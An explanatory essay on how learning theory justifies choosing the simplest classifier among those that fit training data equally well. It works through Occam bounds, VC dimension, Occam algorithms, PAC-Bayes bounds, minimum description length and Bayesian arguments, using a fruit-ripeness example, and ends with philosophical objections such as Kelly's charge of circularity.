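# Classifier complexity as a way to choose among classifiers that fit the training data equally well

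## Many classifiers fit the same training data

A classifier is a rule that gives every possible object a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". In machine learning, a computer works out the rule from labelled examples, and people then apply it to objects that nobody has labelled. For any finite set of examples, a vast number of classifiers label every example correctly but disagree about new cases, so anyone who wants a prediction needs some further reason to choose one. People usually choose the least complex of the classifiers that fit equally well. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well is preferable. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute both what the principle means and what justifies it.

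The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, the number and conciseness of a theory's principles, from parsimony, the number of kinds of thing the theory postulates. A rule for sorting fruit postulates very little, so the debate about classifiers is almost wholly about elegance. The entry also distinguishes two versions of Ockham's razor: an epistemic principle, on which the simpler theory is the rational one to believe, and a methodological principle, on which it is the rational one to work with, whatever one believes. Defending the epistemic principle requires showing that simpler theories are more likely to be true, while the methodological principle can be defended by showing that they are useful to work with.

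### Training error and true error

The standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the basic terms through a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to learn which papayas are tasty from their colour and softness. The training data are the papayas that the newcomer has already tasted, each with its label. A classifier's training error is the fraction of those papayas that it mislabels. A classifier with a training error of zero is consistent with the data, or fits them perfectly. The newcomer cares more about the true error, which is the probability that the classifier mislabels a new papaya from the same source. The newcomer can find the training error by counting but can't compute the true error from the sample, because it depends on the whole population of papayas and their correct labels.

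To connect the two errors, learning theory assumes that the training examples and the new cases are independent draws from one fixed source (the "i.i.d." assumption, for "independent and identically distributed"). On the island, this means the papayas tasted so far are a random pick from the same supply as those still to come. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, likens this substantial assumption to the old philosophical premise that nature is uniform, and notes that specialists disagree about how often it holds. Grünwald thinks it may be quite realistic in some situations, while Shafer is more sceptical.

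Even under this assumption, a classifier can fit the training data perfectly and still predict poorly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that memorises the training data, returning the recorded label for any papaya it contains and "not tasty" for every other papaya. Its training error is zero whatever the data. If half of all papayas are tasty, and colour and softness vary so finely that no new papaya exactly matches one in the training data, its true error is one half, the same as random guessing.

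### Sixteen kinds of fruit

In a smaller case, we can count the classifiers exactly. Suppose a fruit has only four yes-or-no features: whether it comes from the new orchard, whether it is soft, whether it is brown, and whether it is large. That makes 2⁴ = 16 kinds of fruit. A classifier labels each kind "ripe" or "unripe", so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 classifiers. A grower has tested all eight kinds from the old orchard and found them ripe exactly when soft, but has tested none from the new orchard.

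Those results fix a consistent classifier's labels on eight kinds and leave the other eight kinds open, so 2⁸ = 256 consistent classifiers remain. Only four of them ignore colour and size:

| Classifier | Old orchard, soft | Old orchard, hard | New orchard, soft | New orchard, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "soft" | ripe | unripe | ripe | unripe |
| "soft if from the old orchard, hard if from the new" | ripe | unripe | unripe | ripe |
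| "soft and from the old orchard" | ripe | unripe | unripe | unripe |
| "soft or from the new orchard" | ripe | unripe | ripe | ripe |

The first two rows matter most in what follows. Nearly everyone would bet on "soft". The second classifier, the switching rule, has exactly the same record on the training data and gives the opposite label to every fruit from the new orchard. (The third is the memorising rule again, in fruit form.)

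Counting the consistent classifiers does not help the grower choose. If any one of the 256 has its label reversed for a single new-orchard kind, say the large, soft, brown one, the result is still consistent, because the training data contain no such fruit. The 256 classifiers therefore form 128 pairs, and in each pair one classifier labels that kind "ripe" and the other labels it "unripe". The same argument works for each of the eight untested kinds, so the classifiers split 128 to 128 on every one. Testing one more kind leaves 128 consistent classifiers, which split 64 to 64 on each kind still untested. The ties end only when the grower has tested all sixteen kinds and has nothing left to predict. Larger problems have far too many kinds to test them all. Thirty yes/no features give more than a billion kinds, and labelling a million of them would still leave 99.9 per cent tied.

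How much the choice matters depends on where the fruit comes from. Suppose "soft" is correct and 5 per cent of the fruit comes from the new orchard. Then "soft" has a true error of zero, and the switching rule has a true error of 5 per cent. A random sample of twenty fruits will miss the new orchard about 36 per cent of the time, so the grower's position would not be unusual. If half the fruit came from the new orchard, a sample of twenty would miss it about once in a million tries. If the grower closes the old orchard, the switching rule will be wrong every time, and the true error calculated for the old mixture of fruit will no longer apply.

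### Inductive bias

Fitting the training data does not determine how a classifier should label cases outside it, a point that the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory generalise. Any person or algorithm that predicts those labels is relying on something besides the data. This is called inductive bias, and it is whatever makes a learner prefer one classifier to another when both fit the data. A learner without it could only repeat the labels in its training data. "Bias" here does not imply unfairness.

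Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, distinguish two forms of bias. A restriction bias rules out most classifiers before the data come in. The grower might consider only rules that use at most one feature. There are ten of these: "always ripe", "never ripe", and two for each of the four features, one based on its presence and one on its absence. Of the ten, only "soft" is consistent with the tests. A preference bias excludes none of the 65,536 classifiers, but ranks them in advance and selects the highest-ranked one that is consistent. The difference matters when the guess behind the bias is bad. If fruit from the new orchard is ripe when hard, the grower with ten rules can never find the right one, although the grower will at least notice the mounting errors. The grower with a ranking will find it after enough tests.

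A tie-break between classifiers does not have to favour simplicity. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Nobody can predict reoffending perfectly, so the ties are between classifiers of similar accuracy, a situation that statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Singh and Castillo searched for accurate scoring rules using records of about 17,500 releases, and found that rules with quite different weights agreed about individual prisoners much more often than the theoretical worst case requires. That is reassuring, but it does not show that fit alone narrows the field, because all the candidates were short checklists with whole-number weights, and this shared form probably accounts for part of the agreement.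 For the remaining disagreements, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the rules assigns, which is a workable tie-break that does not depend on simplicity.

### Five things called complexity

Most of the literature still focuses on a preference for simplicity, where "complexity" can mean at least five different quantities. Some are properties of a single classifier, and others are properties of a whole class of classifiers.

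A classifier's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down in a code fixed before the data are seen. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal requirement that the sum of 2^(−ℓ(f)) over all classifiers f must not exceed 1, where ℓ(f) is the length assigned to f. Any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another meets this requirement, which implies that at most 2^k classifiers can have a length of k bits or less.

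In one code for the fruit rules, a first bit of 0 means that the rule is one of the ten that use at most one feature, and four more bits identify which. If the first bit is 1, a full table of sixteen labels follows. "Soft" then takes 5 bits. The switching rule takes 17, but only because this particular code has no short codeword for it. The sum is 10/32 + 65,536/131,072, or about 0.81, which is below 1, so the code is valid.

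Kolmogorov complexity replaces the hand-made code with a general programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a classifier is the length of the shortest program in that language that computes it. Any regularity that a program can exploit shortens the description, even if the designer of a code would not have anticipated it. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so people use cruder measures instead.

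One stand-in for complexity is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix a classifier within some family. Yang and colleagues note that a model that stores each parameter in b bits has a description length proportional to b times the number of parameters. The count more naturally describes the family, though writers often treat it as a fact about one classifier. A neural network with a million weights has that many whichever classifier it computes, so the count cannot distinguish between two classifiers that the same network could learn.

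Smoothness and the size of the weights can separate them. A network usually computes a numerical score and compares it with a threshold to choose a label, and the score may change gradually or sharply as the input changes. Large weights allow sharp changes, which is one reason to use their overall size (their "norm") as a measure of complexity. A more direct measure, from *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), multiplies the order of a function's highest derivative by that derivative's share of the combined magnitude of the function and all its derivatives, so a constant function scores zero. Another, from *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), is the effective degree of a polynomial fitted to the trained network. With yes/no features, the nearest equivalent is the number of single-feature changes to a fruit that would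 reverse its label. For "soft" this number is always one, because only a change in softness reverses the label. For the switching rule it is two, because a change of orchard also reverses the label.

Capacity is a property of a class of classifiers, not of a single classifier, and measures how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. For two labels, the standard measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of objects if, for every way of labelling them, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if the class shatters sets of every size.

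Suppose a class consists of all the ways to draw one straight line across a plane and label its two sides differently. Three points that are not in a row have 2³ = 8 possible labellings. A line can separate any one point from the other two, which gives six labellings because the labels can be swapped. A line with all three points on the same side gives the remaining two, so the class shatters the three points. It cannot shatter four, and the lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) show why in two cases. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. (If three or more of the points are in a row, no line can separate a middle point from both its neighbours.) The VC dimension of lines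 in the plane is therefore three. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that separating four points under one labelling is not enough, because shattering requires success under all sixteen.

The class of all 65,536 fruit classifiers shatters all sixteen kinds of fruit, so its VC dimension is 16. The 256 classifiers consistent with the training data shatter the eight untested kinds, which is why they split evenly on each kind from the new orchard. The ten rules that use at most one feature have a VC dimension of three. They produce all eight labellings of three old-orchard fruits when one is only soft, one is only brown and one is only large. Shattering four fruits would take sixteen different rules, and this class has only ten.

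Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a small class has low capacity even if each of its members is complex by any of the usual standards. Ten rules chosen at random from the 65,536 have a VC dimension of at most three, though most of them would have no short description. Conversely, a class can have high capacity even if its classifiers have only one adjustable parameter. An example is the class of rules that label a number x according to whether sin(θx) is positive, where θ is the parameter. With θ large enough, the wave oscillates so fast that it can match any labelling of suitably chosen points, however many there are, so the class has an infinite VC dimension.

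## Simple rules are few, so a good fit is unlikely to be luck

Low capacity and short descriptions both limit how many classifiers a learner can choose from, and statistical learning theory bases its case for simplicity on that limit. A classifier that is wrong half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of labelling twenty random examples correctly. If a learner tries one such classifier and it fits, luck is a poor explanation, but if it tries a million, on average about one will fit by luck. A perfect fit is therefore stronger evidence that a classifier is accurate when the learner had few candidates. Limiting the length of descriptions keeps the number of candidates small, since at most 2^10 = 1,024 classifiers can have ten-bit descriptions.

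### Deriving the bound

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, starts with a single classifier chosen without looking at the data. If its true error is above e, it labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − e. The examples are independent, so it labels all m of them correctly with probability below (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). Setting exp(−em) equal to a small number d gives e = ln(1/d)/m. So a classifier with a true error above ln(1/d)/m has a chance below d of fitting all m examples. For 1,000 examples and d = 0.01, that limit on the error is 0.46 per cent.

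A learner searches through many classifiers, and any of them might fit by luck. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the "union bound"). With N candidates, the chance that some classifier with true error above e fits the data is therefore at most N(1 − e)^m, and the limit on true error rises to (ln N + ln(1/d))/m. Kearns and Vazirani prove this version in *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of their 1994 textbook. This version treats every candidate alike and gives no limit if there are infinitely many candidates.

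The remedy is to divide the total risk d unequally. A classifier with a description of L bits gets the share d × 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the share. The shares must add up to no more than d, so the sum of 2^(−L) over all classifiers must not exceed 1. The code for the fruit rules met this condition, as does every prefix code (one in which no codeword is the beginning of another). We can prove this fact, called the Kraft inequality, with coin flips. If we flip a fair coin repeatedly, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the flips begin with a particular codeword of L bits with probability 2^(−L). They can't begin with two different codewords, since the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

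Putting d × 2^(−L) in place of d in the limit for a single classifier gives the Occam bound. With confidence 1 − d, every consistent classifier satisfies

true error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m,

where L is that classifier's own description length. The bound holds for all of them at once, so the learner may search as widely as it likes and keep whichever consistent classifier it prefers. At 99 per cent confidence, the limits are:

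| Description length | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 50 bits | 3.9% | 0.39% |
| 500 bits | 35% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 bits | 70% | 7.0% |

With 1,000 examples, each bit of description adds about 0.07 percentage points to the limit on the error rate. Listing the 1,000 labels takes 1,000 bits, which gives a limit of about 70 per cent. That limit is useless when the two labels are equally common, because guessing is wrong only half the time. The description has to be shorter than about 715 bits to bring the limit below one half, so the bound gives a useful guarantee only if the classifier compresses the labels it fits. Langford also proves that nobody can improve the bound without extra information.

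### What the bound requires

The learner has to fix the code before seeing the data. Suppose the grower looks at 1,000 test results first and then invents a code in which a single bit stands for the rule that memorises them. The formula would put that rule's true error at no more than about 0.5 per cent, although it could be 50 per cent. Each classifier's share of d limits the chance that a classifier singled out in advance will fit by luck. The memorising rule was singled out because it fits, so its fit is no surprise. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober raised a similar puzzle about choosing among families of curves. Once the data are in, one can always describe a family whose only member fits them perfectly. Sterkenburg answers that the guarantee concerns probabilities before sampling, when nobody could have known which family to describe.

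For the same reason, the 99 per cent is a property of the procedure, not the probability that the grower's classifier is accurate. Concluding that this classifier is accurate takes a further step of reasoning. Sterkenburg mentions an argument, going back to the statistician R. A. Fisher, that either the true error is within the limit or something very unusual has happened, and that it is reasonable to rule out the second possibility.

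The proof also multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the examples are independent. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his framework. His example is a classifier that predicts rain, where days far apart are reasonably close to independent.

The derivation does not assume that short classifiers are more often correct. Suppose the grower takes a random sample of 200 fruits, all from the old orchard, and "soft" and the switching rule both fit. "Soft" takes 5 bits and the switching rule takes 17, so their true errors are at most 4.0 and 8.2 per cent. The two rules disagree about every fruit from the new orchard, but both limits can hold because a sample of 200 with no new-orchard fruit is strong evidence that such fruit is rare (at most 2.3 per cent of the supply, at the same confidence). The shorter rule has the lower error limit, but we can't tell from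 this which rule is right about the new orchard.

### Occam algorithms

A guarantee for short classifiers is useful only if a learner can find one, and finding the shortest consistent classifier is often computationally intractable. In *Occam's razor* (1987), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved that any efficient method of finding a nearly shortest consistent classifier yields a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learner, the name now used for a successful learner in Leslie Valiant's model of learning. A PAC learner is an efficient algorithm that, given enough examples, returns a classifier with a true error of at most e, with confidence 1 − d, for any e and d and any source of examples.

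An Occam algorithm, as Kearns and Vazirani define it, takes m examples with n features each and returns a consistent classifier of at most (ns)^a × m^b bits. Here s is the length of the shortest description of the correct classifier, and a and b are constants, with b below 1. Because b is below 1, the classifier is shorter than the data once m is large enough. A table of all the examples is also a consistent classifier, but it takes n + 1 bits per example, so its length grows in proportion to m.

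The number of examples that suffice depends heavily on b. *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, by Li, Tromp and Vitányi, gives a formula for it. Suppose an algorithm given m examples returns at most 20 × m^b bits, and the learner wants a true error of at most 10 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. If b is 0, meaning the limit on the output doesn't grow with m, the formula gives 277 examples. If b is 0.5 it gives about 77,000, and if b is 0.9 it gives more than 10^24, so an algorithm can satisfy the definition and still be useless in practice.

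Kearns and Vazirani's chapter contains an Occam algorithm that does much better. Suppose the grower records a thousand yes/no features, and a fruit is ripe exactly when five particular conditions on them all hold. The algorithm starts with every possible condition, including both "soft" and "not soft", and deletes any that some ripe fruit fails. This often leaves hundreds of conditions, most of them irrelevant. The algorithm then keeps the condition that excludes the most unripe fruits, then the one that excludes the most of those remaining, and repeats this until every unripe fruit is excluded. Finding the smallest sufficient set would be intractable, but this greedy method needs at most about 5 ln m conditions, where m is the number of training examples, because five are known to be enough. By the union bound, about 3,200 examples are then enough for a true error of at most 10 per cent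 with 99 per cent confidence, compared with about 11,000 without the pruning.

Blumer and his co-authors had shown that compression is sufficient for learning. In *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* (1990), Board and Pitt proved that it is also necessary for many natural classes, so any such class with a PAC learner has an Occam algorithm too. Their construction runs the PAC learner on the sample as if it were the whole population. Given 10,000 examples and a tolerated error of 1 per cent, the learner returns a classifier that mislabels at most 100 of them. Listing these as exceptions makes the classifier consistent with the sample. For larger samples, the construction lowers the tolerated error so that the list grows more slowly than the sample.

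The converse is partial because it applies only to classes where adding a list of exceptions to a classifier gives another classifier in the class. Decision trees, Boolean formulas and computer programs meet this condition, but rectangles do not. In Board and Pitt's version, the length of the output could also depend on the requested confidence, which the original definition did not allow. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) showed that the converse holds without this dependence.

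As Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) point out in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Board and Pitt proved that an Occam algorithm exists for these classes, but did not show that it predicts better than other PAC learners. Keinath-Esmail and Louis defend Occam algorithms on practical grounds. Because complexity cannot go below zero, a learner that knows little about the problem can always start with the shortest descriptions and raise the complexity limit until the right classifier is included.

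Li and colleagues refined the measure of length. A classifier can have a long description merely because its format is wasteful, so they count the bits needed to specify the algorithm's output to someone who already knows the correct answer. This is a conditional Kolmogorov complexity, and it limits how many different wrong outputs the algorithm could return. They apply it to DNA sequencing, where a laboratory reconstructs a sequence of about three billion letters from random fragments of about 500. The usual method merges the fragments with the largest overlaps and may return a sequence twice as long as necessary. Listing every letter of that output would give a very long description, but someone who knows the true sequence could specify it by where certain fragments sit and how they join. This reduces the number of fragments that the theorem requires by a factor of about seven.

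### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

A plane contains more straight lines than there are finite strings, so no code can give every line its own description. The union bound can be applied to labellings instead. A thousand points have 2^1000 possible labellings, a number with 302 digits, but a class with a VC dimension of v can produce no more of them than there are ways to choose v or fewer points from the thousand. Lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three, so they can produce at most about 167 million labellings.

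Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), adapted Vapnik and Chervonenkis's earlier work to turn this count into a guarantee. They considered a second sample of the same size as the first. A classifier with a true error above e that fits the first m examples would probably make at least em/2 mistakes on the next m. For any one labelling with that many mistakes, randomly shuffling the 2m examples puts all the mistakes in the second half with probability at most 2^(−em/2). The chance that some classifier in the class fits the first m examples but has a true error above e is therefore at most 2 × G × 2^(−em/2), where G is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on 2m points. By this bound, a straight line that perfectly separates 1,000 examples has, with 99 per cent confidence, a true error of at most 7.6 per cent.

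Blumer and colleagues also proved that a class is learnable in this sense only if its VC dimension is finite. The number of parameters does not determine whether a class is learnable. The sine rules have only one adjustable parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite, so they are not learnable. However large the sample, there is some source of examples on which a consistent sine rule is likely to do badly.

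The general bounds are often loose because they hold for every possible source of examples. Blumer and colleagues give the example of learning what counts as a "medium build", which they define for men as a weight of 150 to 185 pounds and a height of 5'4" to 6'0". On a chart of height against weight this is a rectangle, and a learner can draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. A direct proof shows that 240 examples are enough for a true error of 10 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, while their general formula, applied to rectangles, gives about 2,250.

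### Trading fit for simplicity

So far the learner has insisted on a perfect fit. Real data contain mistakes and borderline cases, and a classifier that accommodates every one of them may need a very long description. Langford gives a limit for a single classifier that makes some errors on the sample, and dividing d into shares as before extends it to all the classifiers in a code:

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2m).

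With 1,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, a 50-bit classifier that mislabels 5 per cent of the training data has a true error of at most 19 per cent. For a 500-bit classifier that fits the data perfectly, the same formula gives a limit of 42 per cent, and the sharper bound for perfect fits gives 35 per cent. Based on these limits, the simpler classifier is the better choice even though it fits the training data worse.

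Vapnik and Chervonenkis's method of structural risk minimisation, which they published in 1974, makes the same trade with whole classes. The learner arranges classes in a sequence, usually one of increasing capacity. A learner that wants to enclose the positive examples in a convex polygon might start with triangles, then allow four sides, then five. The class of all convex polygons has an infinite VC dimension, but each class in this sequence has a finite one. The learner also gives each class a weight, with the weights adding up to no more than 1, and then picks the classifier with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty. As Sterkenburg presents it, the penalty is proportional to

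√((VC dimension − ln(weight) + ln(1/d)) / m).

If every class contains a single classifier, only the weights differ, and the method becomes a trade between fit and description length.

The method is meant to control two sources of error. If a class is too simple, even its best member may be inaccurate (the "approximation error"). If the class is too rich, the learner may pick a member much worse than the best because it happens to fit random features of the sample (the "estimation error"). Richer classes usually reduce the first error and increase the second. Training error gives the learner some idea of the first, and the penalty limits the second. Machine learning practitioners call any such penalty regularisation. The penalty shrinks as the sample grows, so the learner can choose polygons with more sides once there is enough data to support them.

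### PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam bound charges a classifier for its whole description, even if a huge number of similar classifiers would have fitted equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds remove this waste. Before seeing the data, the learner spreads a total weight of 1 over the classifiers, which is called the prior and written P. After seeing the data, it chooses a second distribution Q, and it makes each prediction with a classifier drawn at random from Q. If every classifier that Q can draw is consistent, then with confidence 1 − d their average true error is at most

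(KL(Q‖P) + ln((m + 1)/d)) / m.

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much Q differs from P. If Q puts all its weight on one classifier with a prior weight of 2^(−L), the divergence is L ln 2, and the result is the Occam bound with a slightly larger second term. If Q instead spreads its weight over a set of classifiers in proportion to their prior weights, the divergence depends only on the set's total prior weight.

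Suppose that 2^450 classifiers fit the data and that each takes 500 bits to describe. Their combined weight is 2^(−50), so the bound on their average error depends on 50 bits instead of 500. With 1,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, their average true error is at most 4.6 per cent, whereas the Occam bound for any one of them is 35 per cent. The guarantee covers only the average, so some members of the set could be much worse. PAC-Bayes bounds also work when the parameters vary continuously and no exact setting has a finite description, so researchers have been able to compute them for neural networks.

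### A justification relative to a choice of classes

A guarantee for simple classes gives a reason to prefer them only with a further argument. Sterkenburg supplied one in 2025, which he calls a means-ends argument. A learner should want two guarantees: that training error is a good indication of true error, and that the classifier with the lowest training error is close to the best in its class. By the VC theorem, the learner can have both only if the class has a finite VC dimension, and both become stronger as the dimension falls. So the learner should keep the class simple. Simple here means low in capacity, which does not depend on how anyone describes the classifiers.

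The argument justifies a method relative to a class of rules that the learner has already chosen. Suppose that the switching rule is correct and all sixteen kinds of fruit are equally common. Each of the ten rules that use at most one feature then has a true error of exactly 50 per cent. The guarantees still hold, and a grower who considers only those ten rules will pick one that is as good as any of them, but it will be no better than guessing. With a reasonably large sample, the training error will also be close to 50 per cent, so the grower will know to expect poor predictions.

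The computer scientist Pedro Domingos had made a similar point in 1999 as an objection. The theorems guarantee accuracy only if a small class, chosen before seeing the data, happens to contain an accurate classifier, and they don't show how to choose that class. Sterkenburg accepts this, since the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a class that suits every problem. He thinks people always start with some beliefs, and that it is reasonable for a theory of learning to explain how to proceed from them. Those beliefs also keep the argument for simplicity from leading to the absurd choice of the simplest possible class, which contains only one classifier and leaves nothing to learn.

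The 2025 argument doesn't help much when someone lacks the knowledge to commit to a simple class, as is usual in deep learning. In his 2026 paper on regularisation, Sterkenburg therefore extends the argument to structural risk minimisation, where the learner needs only a ranked sequence of classes. Critics could call this extension circular. Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco had compared structural risk minimisation with plain minimisation of training error, and found that it had better guarantees if the truth lay in the simple class and worse ones if the truth lay in the complex class. The philosopher John Norton goes further and treats talk of simplicity as a stand-in for particular facts about the subject. On either view, preferring simplicity seems to help only if the world is simple.

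Sterkenburg replies that the preference is a strategy, and he quotes the statistician Peter Grünwald's remark that a strategy can be clever or stupid but not true or false. This one is clever because, even at worst, it raises the limit on estimation error only slightly. Suppose there are a hundred nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, all equally weighted, and the confidence is 95 per cent. If the best classifier is already in the 25th class, the limit is 44 per cent smaller than for a learner that treats all hundred classes as one. If the best classifier appears only in the 100th, the limit is about 2 per cent larger. The strategy gives a smaller limit unless the best classifier first appears in one of the last five classes.

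Sterkenburg acknowledges that a small loss is little help if the limit for the full hundred classes was already too weak to use. But he adds that the result usually shows whether the learner was unlucky. If the method selects a classifier from an early class, the training error is a reliable guide, and a high error is a reason to start again with different classes. If it selects one from a late class, that is a sign that the sequence suited the problem badly. This reasoning doesn't require believing beforehand that the truth lies in an early class.

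The weakest premise is that a learner must trade fit for simplicity to get these guarantees. Sterkenburg proves that minimising training error alone can't deliver comparable guarantees when the combined class has an infinite VC dimension. He doesn't prove that every other method fails, and he mentions cross-validation, in which the learner repeatedly tests classifiers on data held back from training, as a possible exception. The learner can also choose the order of the classes. A grower could put a small class containing the switching rule first and a larger one containing "soft" second, and the same theorems would apply.

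## Minimum description length and the Bayesian case for simplicity

The Occam bound uses description length only to limit the number of candidates, while the minimum description length principle (MDL) minimises the length itself. It assumes that learning means finding regularities, and that any regularity can be used to write the data in fewer bits. Under MDL, the best classifier is the one that most shortens the description of the labels.

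Grünwald illustrates the premise in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with three sequences of 10,000 bits. A one-line program can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times. For a sequence of fair coin tosses, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. A random sequence with four times as many 0s as 1s falls in between, at about 7,200 bits.

### A rule and its exceptions

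The simplest version of MDL uses a two-part code. Suppose two people have the same list of 100 fruits, but only one of them knows which are ripe. She could send the other person 100 bits, one for each fruit. She could also send a classifier followed by a list of the fruits it gets wrong, so that the other person can apply the classifier and reverse its labels for those fruits. MDL selects the classifier that makes the whole message shortest.

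Suppose rule A takes 10 bits to describe and makes three mistakes, while rule B takes 60 bits and makes none. The number of mistakes could be anything from 0 to 100, so stating it takes log₂ 101, or about 7 bits. There are 161,700 ways to choose three fruits from 100, so identifying the three exceptions takes about 17 more bits.

| Part of the message | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | 10 bits | 60 bits |
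| The number of mistakes | 7 bits | 7 bits |
| Which fruits they are | 17 bits | 0 bits |
| Total | 34 bits | 67 bits |

Both messages are shorter than the plain list of labels, and MDL selects A. It would still select A, by a fraction of a bit, if A made 12 mistakes, but would select B if A made 13. If A made no mistakes, encoding the exceptions would take the same number of bits for both rules, so only the length of the rule would matter. MDL therefore selects the shortest of the classifiers that fit the training data perfectly.

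Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978, partly inspired by Kolmogorov's work on program length. Chris Wallace and his colleagues had been developing a closely related method, minimum message length, since 1968. Rissanen thought statisticians should not assume that some true distribution had generated their data. They have only the data and various languages for describing them, and "noise" is whatever they cannot compress using a given language. On this view, the three exceptions are noise relative to rule A but not to rule B.

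The choice of code for the rules is a problem, because a different code could give B the short description and A the long one. Rissanen's later work, which Grünwald calls refined MDL, avoids this for many families of hypotheses by using one code for a whole family. The complexity of a family is then roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable hypotheses in it. Grünwald's example is a pair of formulas from psychology, Stevens's and Fechner's, that relate the intensity of a light to how bright it looks. When researchers generated small samples from Fechner's formula, Stevens's still fitted better 67 per cent of the time, because it is more flexible. Refined MDL therefore assigns Stevens's formula a higher complexity, even though both formulas have two adjustable parameters.

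### The same choice in Bayesian terms

A Bayesian learner gives each classifier a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability the classifier assigns to the observed labels, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. As in the PAC-Bayes bounds, a classifier of L bits can have a prior weight of 2^(−L). If the labels are assumed to have no noise, every classifier that fits the data perfectly assigns probability 1 to the observed labels, so the data don't change the odds between these classifiers. If a 10-bit rule and a 60-bit rule both fit, the odds in favour of the shorter one are 2^50, or about a quadrillion, to 1.

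To compare rules that make mistakes, the learner also needs an assumption about how mistakes arise. A common one is that each label is reversed independently with the same unknown probability, and that all values of that probability are equally likely beforehand. The probability of the 100 labels given rule A is then 1/(101 × 161,700). The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability is the 24 bits listed in the table for A's exceptions. The odds for A over B are about 7 billion to one. In general, the rule with the shortest message has the highest posterior probability.

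### The Bayesian Occam effect

A prior of 2^(−L) favours short rules by design. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a 2021 textbook, contrasts this deliberate preference with an effect that the physicist David MacKay called automatic in Bayesian inference. The textbook concludes that a Bayesian comparing whole families of hypotheses need not favour the simpler family in advance.

The comparison uses each family's marginal likelihood, which is the average probability that its members assign to the data, weighted by their priors. As *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) explains, a family that can produce only a few data sets gives each of them a high probability. A flexible family has to spread the same total probability over many data sets, so it gives less to each.

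In the fruit example, suppose the grower gives equal prior probability to two families, the ten rules that use at most one feature and the full set of 65,536 classifiers, and treats the members of each family as equally likely. Only one of the ten rules, "soft", fits the eight tests, so the results have a probability of 1/10 under the small family. In the full set, 256 classifiers fit, so the probability is 1/256. The odds are now 25.6 to 1 in favour of the small family, and the grower should be about 98 per cent confident that a soft fruit from the new orchard is ripe.

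This confidence is justified only to the extent that the priors within the families are. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* also gives cases in which the family with the higher marginal likelihood predicts new data worse.

### The charge of circularity

In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, the philosopher Kevin Kelly (2005) says he thinks both Bayesian arguments assume what they should prove. He compares Ockham's razor to a broken thermometer. The razor always favours simple theories, however complex the truth is, so its preference can't carry information about the truth. A Bayesian who gives simple theories high priors will end up favouring them, but the same procedure would explain a preference for any other kind of theory.

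Kelly argues that the automatic effect only moves the bias toward simplicity into the prior probabilities of the theories' individual versions. Suppose a simple theory can be true in one way and a complex theory in k ways, and that the evidence fits the simple theory and just one version of the complex one. If the two theories start with equal probability, and the complex theory's share is split equally among its versions, the simple theory ends up k times as probable. But it was already k times as probable as each version of the complex theory before the evidence came in, and the evidence doesn't favor either of the two that remain.

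By giving the two families equal probability, the grower made "soft" over 6,500 times as probable as the switching rule before testing any fruit, and the tests left that ratio unchanged. If the grower had instead given all 65,536 classifiers equal probability, the 256 survivors would still be equally probable, and a soft fruit from the new orchard would have an even chance of being ripe. Treating the families equally therefore favors some classifiers over others, and Kelly sees no neutral way to choose.

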